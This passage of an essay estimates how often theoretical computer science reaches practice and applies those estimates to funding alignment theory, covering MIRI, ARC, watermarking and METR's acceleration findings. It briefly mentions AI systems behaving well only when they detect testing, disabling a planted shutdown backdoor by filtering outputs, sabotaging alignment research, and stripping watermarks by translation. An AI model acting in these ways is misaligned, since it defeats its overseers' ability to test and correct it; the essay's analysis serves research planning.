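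A better test is an algorithm that people called galactic before anyone knew whether it would be used. In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, a method for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A reader of the 2010 post offered it as an example of a galactic algorithm, and another replied that someone had already implemented it, though not efficiently. The label was premature, since by 2024 Apple was using a much faster descendant to let iPhones look up unknown callers without revealing their numbers to the server.

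These examples justify publishing galactic algorithms, but they are again a list of successes. When someone asked what share of the algorithms at the leading theory conferences is galactic, one reader guessed 95 percent for STOC and FOCS, which cover all of theory, and 75 percent for SODA, which specializes in algorithms. This is one of the few attempts to estimate the share that fails.

### Practice that came before theory

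Some theory explains methods that engineers were already using. The simplex method worked for 54 years before smoothed analysis gave a good explanation of why, and theorists still can't fully explain SAT solvers or large neural networks. A theory that came after a method can't have caused it, so counting such explanations would exaggerate how often theory reaches practice.

An explanation that comes late can still lead to a better method. In 1957 Stuart Lloyd of Bell Labs described k-means, now the standard way to divide points into k groups. It picks k centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. It usually finishes quickly but can settle on bad groups if the starting centers are badly placed.

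In 2007 David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed choosing the starting centers one at a time, so that a point's chance of becoming the next center is proportional to the square of its distance from the nearest existing one. They proved that the expected error is at most

8(ln k + 2)

times the smallest possible error. For ten groups that is a factor of about 34, which is too loose to reassure anyone. But the rule works much better than the guarantee suggests, and scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, uses it by default. So theory made a small, useful improvement to a method that had existed for fifty years without it.

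An explanation that arrives after a method is in use can also fail without affecting practice. Liu traces the standard method for computing edit distance to a 1968 paper by Taras Vintsyuk, 47 years before the SETH-based argument that no method could be much faster. Programs that used the method worked just as well after that argument lost its support.

### The 1996 dispute

In 1996 theorists argued publicly about whether their field should be judged by its practical use. A committee led by Richard Karp, which included Alfred Aho and Christos Papadimitriou, wrote a report on the field's goals. The report urged theorists to work more closely with the rest of computer science and to have more effect on important applications.

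In *Theory of Computation*, Goldreich and Wigderson (1996) called the main recommendations "wrong and extremely dangerous to the very existance" of the field. They wanted theory judged as a fundamental science, not as an "engineering subcontractor".

In a shorter version of the essay, Goldreich and Wigderson credited theory with "enormous technological progress". They attributed the field's success to the quality of its researchers, their independence and the fundamental questions they ask. So the two sides disagreed partly about values and partly about what makes research useful. The committee wanted theorists to pay more attention to applications, while Goldreich and Wigderson thought useful results would follow if theorists were free to pursue deep questions.

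There was some overlap between the sides. *Strategic Directions for Research in Theory of Computing* (Condon, Fich and colleagues, September 1996) stressed the importance of sustaining research at the core of the field. David Johnson, one of its writers, had also served on Karp's committee.

Interactive proofs support Goldreich and Wigderson's view, because engineers had no reason to invent such proofs. SAT solvers and separation logic support the committee's view, because their inventors worked on problems that programmers and chip designers already had. These examples can't settle which policy produces more useful theory, because they are all successes and a fair comparison would have to include failures.

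Kellogg Insight reports that papers cited directly by patents are four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their field. This suggests that useful work and important work often overlap, which weakens the fear that attention to applications must lower the quality of research. But inventors and patent examiners may be more likely to find and cite papers that are already famous.

The disagreement about values remains. Someone who wants to understand computation has no reason to consider a theorem a failure just because no product uses it. How often theory is used matters only to people who fund it for something other than understanding.

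### An estimate

The available evidence allows only a rough estimate. Here, a result counts as used if a working system outside research came to depend on it within 50 years of publication. An impossibility proof counts if it changed at least one engineering decision. A result can count even if engineers didn't need the theorem.

| Type of result | Results in standard textbooks | Papers at leading theory conferences |
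|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 30–60% | 2–20% |
| Definitions | 15–50% | 1–15% |
| Proofs of possibility | 10–30% | 1–10% |
| Impossibility proofs | 5–50% | 1–10% |

The range for textbook algorithms comes from Sherry and Thompson's count of 276 algorithms, including improvements, for 113 problems. If programmers use exactly one algorithm for each problem, 41 percent of the algorithms are in use. If they use none for a fifth of the problems and one for each of the rest, the share falls to 33 percent. If they use two for half of the problems and one for each of the rest, it rises to 61 percent.

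For algorithms published at conferences, the estimate starts with the share of papers that patents cite directly. For theory, that share is probably between 5 percent (about half the rate for leading science venues) and 20 percent (the rate for leading HCI venues). If inventors consider 44 percent of those citations important, between 2 and 9 percent of the papers mattered to a patent. Doubling the upper figure to allow for free software and other uses that leave no patent gives about 18 percent. The reader's guess about galactic algorithms is compatible with this, since it leaves between 5 and 25 percent that might be practical.

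The other rows are judgments. Definitions and proofs of possibility should have lower rates than algorithms because they are further from a working method. Impossibility proofs in textbooks have the widest range because their effects are hard to trace.

Across all types, perhaps 20 to 50 percent of textbook results are ever used, and perhaps 2 to 15 percent of papers at leading conferences, most likely about 5 percent. A funder choosing among new proposals should start from the range for conference papers, because nobody knows in advance which results will end up in textbooks.

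Someone could improve on this estimate without much difficulty by choosing 200 papers at random from the theory conferences of the 1970s and 1980s and tracing what happened to each. If ten had been useful, the rate for that period would very likely be between 2 and 9 percent.

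## What the record implies for funding alignment theory

Foundational alignment researchers look for definitions, theorems and impossibility results about aligned AI instead of running experiments on current models. If their work fares like earlier theory, engineers will never use most of it, and the rest will take a decade or more to reach them. Many funders of this research expect AI systems far more capable than today's within a few years. The case for funding it therefore depends on whether such theory is worth a long wait and whether AI could make the wait much shorter.

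### Arguments for funding it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was an early advocate of mathematical work on alignment. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, gave one version of the argument in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. Suppose rain and sprinklers are unrelated, but both tend to go with wet grass. If wet grass caused both, they would be related, so the data suggest that rain and sprinklers cause wet grass. Engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds.

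Muehlhauser hoped that alignment would follow the same path, but warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

*MIRI's Approach* explains how the institute chose its problems. Its researchers asked what they still couldn't do even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. For example, nobody knows how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find the carbon atoms, and it would have to keep finding them after learning that atoms have parts.

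The essay compares this with chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly. Practical programs can't search every line of play, but they use the same basic ideas. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years after Shannon's description. The essay concludes that people have a good record of laying foundations decades in advance, and cites Turing, Shannon and Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who put probability theory on a firm basis.

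These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often such attempts work. A wait of 46 years is also discouraging for anyone who expects to need the result soon.

A better argument is that tests can't establish whether an AI system will keep behaving well in situations unlike any it was trained on, or whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Aaronson points out that any system a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing. Existing theorems do very little to resolve these questions. The guarantees of PAC learning, for example, apply only when new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. According to a comment in Aaronson's *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI argued in 2022 that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer enough for safety. Cryptographers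 turned to proofs because they couldn't rely on testing alone either.

Defenders of mathematical work also argue that slow research may still arrive in time, because forecasts of AI progress may be wrong and regulation could delay the most dangerous systems. They add that methods that work on the first very capable systems may fail on later ones. Mathematicians also need little equipment, and many would not switch to experimental work if funding for theory ran out.

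### Arguments against

Critics of MIRI's program doubt that a mathematical account of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems companies build. The best-known account of this kind, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, and there is no well-known case of engineers using it to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. If developers can train systems to reason in ways that people approve of, they may never need such an account.

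*Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* describes a different problem, the "elegance trap", in which researchers get promising early results and then keep extending their program long after it has stopped producing new ideas. The essay also criticizes some projects for being researchers' existing hobbies under a new name, and others for being jargon without content, which funders lack the background to recognize. But it also criticizes people who dismiss any theory they don't understand, and notes that mathematicians such as Georg Cantor and Andrew Wiles made great discoveries by pursuing ideas they found elegant.

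The record gives funders reason to worry both about supporting theory that can't be applied and about abandoning useful theory too early. Theorists published many PRAM algorithms for a computer that nobody could build, while researchers wrongly gave up on Gomory's cuts for decades. A funder in 1985 would have had trouble telling which line of work would turn out to be useful.

The third argument is about time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026. Some research groups have already changed their plans. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of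 how neural networks work. It now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because AI systems have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating now.

### Watermarking

The fastest result to reach practice is a method for marking text written by AI. Aaronson devised it in 2022, during a leave at OpenAI. A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and normally a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme makes a choice that looks random but depends on a secret key:

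1. For each possible token i, compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. The computation uses a pseudorandom function, a tool from theoretical cryptography whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
2. Choose the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave it.

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.75 and "big" 0.25. If the two words' numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, their scores are about 0.12 and 0.66, so the program writes "big". Over many such choices it writes "large" three quarters of the time, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer.

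Anyone with the key can recompute the number for each token in a document. In text from another source, the numbers average 0.5. In marked text, the average is higher because the method tends to choose tokens with high numbers. If every choice were like the one above, the average would be about 0.63. Over 100 choices, unmarked text would reach that average less than once in 100,000 attempts. The method can't detect the mark if the model was certain of every token, because the key then had no effect on which tokens were chosen.

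OpenAI never used the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave. Google DeepMind uses a method that Aaronson calls extremely similar as part of SynthID, which has marked text from Gemini since 2024. The lag was about two years, as short as that of consistent hashing. The method was practical from the start, ran on existing systems, and met a need companies already had.

Watermarking would probably have appeared about the same time without Aaronson, since researchers at the University of Maryland published a different scheme in January 2023. Its usefulness is also limited, because a student can remove the mark by having a chatbot write an essay in French and translating it, and few people outside Google have access to the detector. The mark shows where a text came from, but not whether the system that wrote it is aligned.

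A related idea might do more for alignment. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that someone can hide a backdoor in certain machine learning models so well that finding it would require solving a hard cryptographic problem. Developers could use such a backdoor as a secret shutdown command. But Aaronson notes that other researchers have found technical problems with the paper, and that a system might disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by filtering its own outputs. Nobody has yet defined what would make a backdoor "unremovable".

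### Explaining neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley founded by the theorist Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the system to avoid those outputs. But rare failures are hard to find. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of including such an input.

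ARC therefore looks for ways to estimate a network's average behavior from its structure, without running it. For example, ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If its input follows a standard bell curve, running it on 10,000 random inputs estimates its average output with a typical error of 0.006. But calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running it.

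ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that for any computation with random inputs, some structural estimate is at least as good as random sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that is more accurate than sampling for wide networks of a simple type with random weights. The method carries a summary of the distribution of values from each layer to the next. In June 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), uses a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each.

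However, random networks don't do anything useful. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, for trained networks, to be much harder. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no precise definition of the kind of estimate it wants and does not fully understand any nontrivial example of how to find the structure that training adds to a network. ARC has also spent very little time recently on what the system should be aligned to. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends a critique by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

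Another of Christiano's conjectures is that whenever a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network, such as never producing a certain kind of output on any input, there is a short explanation that a computer can check. Aaronson doubts this, since a network might have the property for reasons too complicated to explain. He and the student John Dunbar worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. The ReLU activation function fails their test because its average output is 0.399 instead of 0. This is useful groundwork, but still several steps away from anything a developer could use.

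### Older results on idealized agents

MIRI's early work also produced theorems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI system that would replace itself with an improved version only after proving that the new version's reasoning is sound. Gödel's work implies that a consistent system can't prove its own logic is sound, so the simplest design can approve only successors with weaker logic.

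In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Patrick LaVictoire and others showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in this game without being exploited, if each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will.

No AI product seems to depend on either result. This kind of theory may have had its clearest practical effect on AI development rather than alignment. According to *MIRI's Approach*, DeepMind's founders counted Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, among four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

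### Who pays

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Only part of the money goes to theory, because the projects include cognitive science and experimental work as well as mathematics, learning theory and economics. Goldwasser, whose work on interactive proofs took decades to become useful, is on the advisory board.

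In February the UK government announced a second round for the summer of 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). But the UK AI Security Institute now says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Aaronson a three-year grant in 2025 to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin. The group also wants to consult for alignment researchers who have a problem that theory might solve. Aaronson writes that finding good problems has been the main difficulty.

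The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans for a £59 million program (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*) because AI advanced faster than it expected. In 2024, the program aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should release powerful systems only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, wrote that he had canceled a competition to build specialized AI for this purpose because he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon.

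*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modeling and verification, and judged international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity but still pays for theory, including a common mathematical language for describing many kinds of systems. Ammann compares this ambition with Edgar Codd's relational model of databases, published in 1970, on which the language SQL was based. Codd's model took about nine years to reach a commercial SQL product, but ARIA's program ends in 2027. ARIA still reviews applications every quarter but expects to fund only a few.

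### The chance of being useful in time

A simple model shows how much the wait matters. Suppose that a new theoretical result has a probability p of ever being useful, and that if it is useful, its lag follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. The chance that it is in use within t years is then

p × Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where m is the median lag, σ measures the spread, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Take p = 30 percent, m = 18 years and σ = 0.6, which puts about two thirds of lags between 10 and 33 years. For t = 5, the number in the outer brackets is −2.13. Only 1.6 percent of the curve is below that, so the chance is about 0.5 percent. If the median lag were 4.5 years, the chance would be about 17 percent.

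| Years available | Median lag 18 years | Median lag 9 years | Median lag 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 5% | 17% | 27% |
| 20 | 17% | 27% | 30% |

Values repeat along the diagonals because only the ratio of time to lag matters. Making theory four times as fast has the same effect as having four times as long. A policy that delays dangerous AI systems by 15 years would therefore help theory as much as a fourfold speed-up.

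The table's inputs are debatable. The 17 past cases with known lags have a wider spread (σ of about 0.85) because two of them took under five years. Using that spread raises the chance of use within five years, at a median lag of 18 years, to about 2 percent. But those cases are all successes, and a 30 percent chance of ever being used is generous for a typical piece of theory. The best guess for papers at leading conferences is about 5 percent, which would divide every figure in the table by six. The lags are also measured from publication, so they exclude the years spent proving the result.

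If a fund the size of the Alignment Project supported 60 projects, each with a 0.5 percent chance of producing a useful result within five years, it could expect about 0.3 useful results, at roughly £90 million each. If each project had a 17 percent chance, it could expect ten, at about £2.6 million each. This model counts a result as useful if some working system uses it, so it would count watermarking as well as a result that prevented a catastrophe, which might be a bargain even at £90 million.

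By this model, we also can't conclude much from MIRI's 2013 theorems still being unused. If they started with a 30 percent chance of ever becoming useful, 13 years without a use should lower that to about 23 percent.

### Which steps AI speeds up

The more hopeful figure applies only if AI shortens lags by a factor of four. The most direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the estimate that included other companies' models was 1.4.

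None of these figures reaches four, and they measure progress in building AI, not how long theory takes to become useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The pace may still increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

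A general speed-up may not help alignment theory. If AI halves the time theory takes to become useful but also halves the time until dangerous systems arrive, the chance that the theory is ready in time stays the same. That chance improves only if AI speeds up theory more than it speeds up AI development.

AI has made proofs much faster to produce. ARC spent about a person-year on a stronger version of its sampling principle, which held that structural estimates could always beat sampling by a certain margin. ARC wanted a purely formal target so that AI systems could search for good estimates by themselves. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as ARC was about to publish. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. Hilton and colleagues now consider the project a strategic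 mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. ARC is putting more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure.

AI also speeds up experiments that have a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that have benchmarks, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. The study excluded problems where success is hard to measure, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

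That distinction is central to an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on automating alignment research. People can check empirical work with experiments and formal work with proof checkers. For conceptual work, such as deciding what "aligned" should mean, they mostly have to think it through, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to improve the methods for evaluating the other kinds of research. But he worries that there may not be enough time, and that AI systems with goals of their own might sabotage the research.

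Theoretical computer science is already short of people who can evaluate results, and producing more theorems doesn't get theory into practice sooner if nobody can say which ones to use. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the STOC 2027 list has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools that let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. Authors may now submit at most five papers, under their own names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

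| Step | Speed-up from AI so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proving or refuting a precise statement | Very large | ARC's conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Writing and verifying code | Large | Proofs for 123 software libraries |
| Running experiments with a clear score | Large | Automated work on ten kinds of misbehavior |
| Choosing the right definition | Small or unknown | ARC still lacks one for its central concept |
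| Judging which results matter | Small, with a growing backlog | STOC's new rules |
| Creating demand and agreeing on standards | Little sign of any | Eight years for NIST to standardize ML-KEM |

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can shorten the lag. If AI made the work in half of an 18-year lag ten times as fast and left the other half alone, the lag would still be almost ten years, and the chance of a result being useful within five years would be about 4 percent. To cut the lag to 4.5 years, AI would have to eliminate three quarters of it.

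The past cases differ a good deal in how much AI could have shortened the delay. For Gomory's cuts, about 37 of the 41 years passed before researchers discovered how to make them work, which today's AI might have done quickly. Faster research would have made little difference for public-key encryption, because its 19-year delay was mostly a wait for customers.

The later steps may go faster for alignment theory, because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, already want better safety methods, and can change their software without waiting for a new chip or an international standard. These steps could take months instead of years, as watermarking suggests, provided that the method doesn't drive away customers. This is the best reason to think 18 years is too pessimistic for alignment, but it applies only to results that already come with a usable method.

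### Where the analogy breaks

The successful theories had goals that researchers could state precisely. Shannon could take the goal of chess from its rules, and a decoder succeeds if it recovers the message. Where the goal was vague, as with secrecy or privacy, the breakthrough was a good definition. Alignment has no agreed definition, and debate between AI systems only partly avoids the need for one. In past cases, definitions also tended to take longer than algorithms to reach practical use.

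Most earlier theory had no deadline. Gomory's cuts were as useful in 1999 as they would have been in 1969. But a theory of alignment may be useless if it arrives after people have lost control of an AI system. In his essay, Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for this, "philosophy with a deadline".

Earlier fields could also recover from mistakes. OAEP became a standard with an invalid proof, and theorists repaired the proof before anyone exploited the gap. With a very capable AI system, developers might not get a second attempt. Theorists usually cite this as a reason to want proofs, but it also makes flawed proofs more dangerous. *MIRI's Approach* describes a 2002 experiment in which an automated search was supposed to design an oscillator. The circuit it found instead worked as a radio and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board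 would have missed this, as the essay points out, and so would a proof about the simulated board.

This last difference may be smaller than it seems. AI systems already misbehave in ways that developers can detect and study, so researchers get some practice on failures that are not fatal. How much this helps depends on whether more capable systems fail in similar ways, and no one has proved whether they will.

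### What a funder could select for

Most of the past results that became useful fastest had someone waiting to use them, so a funder can ask applicants to name a developer or evaluator who would use the result and say what that person would do differently. An impossibility proof can pass this test if it would stop someone from continuing a costly project, as the counterexample did for ARC.

A funder can also pay people to apply theory that already exists. In the timing model, a new result has a 0.5 percent chance of coming into use within the next five years. The chance is 5 percent for a result that has already gone unused for 20 years, because much of its lag may be over. Aaronson's consulting group is one way to organize this work.

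Given ARC's experience, it makes little sense to pay a team for a year to prove a precisely stated conjecture before AI systems have tried it. Proof attempts need a computing budget, and money for people is better spent on formulating definitions, checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real networks, and explaining results to engineers. Prizes such as ARC's suit problems whose solutions can be clearly scored, because the funder pays only for results and doesn't have to judge the applicants' theories.

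Small first grants would limit the damage from bad choices. The funder could renew a grant only if the theory correctly predicted something about an existing model that the researchers didn't already know. This would help guard against favoring theories for their elegance, and it would give funders without a mathematical background a result they can check.

These criteria have serious drawbacks. Requiring a test on today's models favors theories about those models, but the main reason to want theory is that future systems may behave differently. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff could not have named a customer for zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, and a funder who required one would have rejected them. The usual reply, that a 40-year lag is too long for alignment, is persuasive only if one is confident that the deadline is near. The table shows how much more valuable theory is if the deadline is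 further away.

The criteria also conflict. Problems with clear scores are the easiest to judge, but AI is also the most likely to solve them without a grant. Conceptual work most needs people, but it is the work funders are worst at evaluating. Better reviewers would help more than better rules, but experienced theorists who also understand current AI systems are rare, and most of them would rather do research than read proposals.
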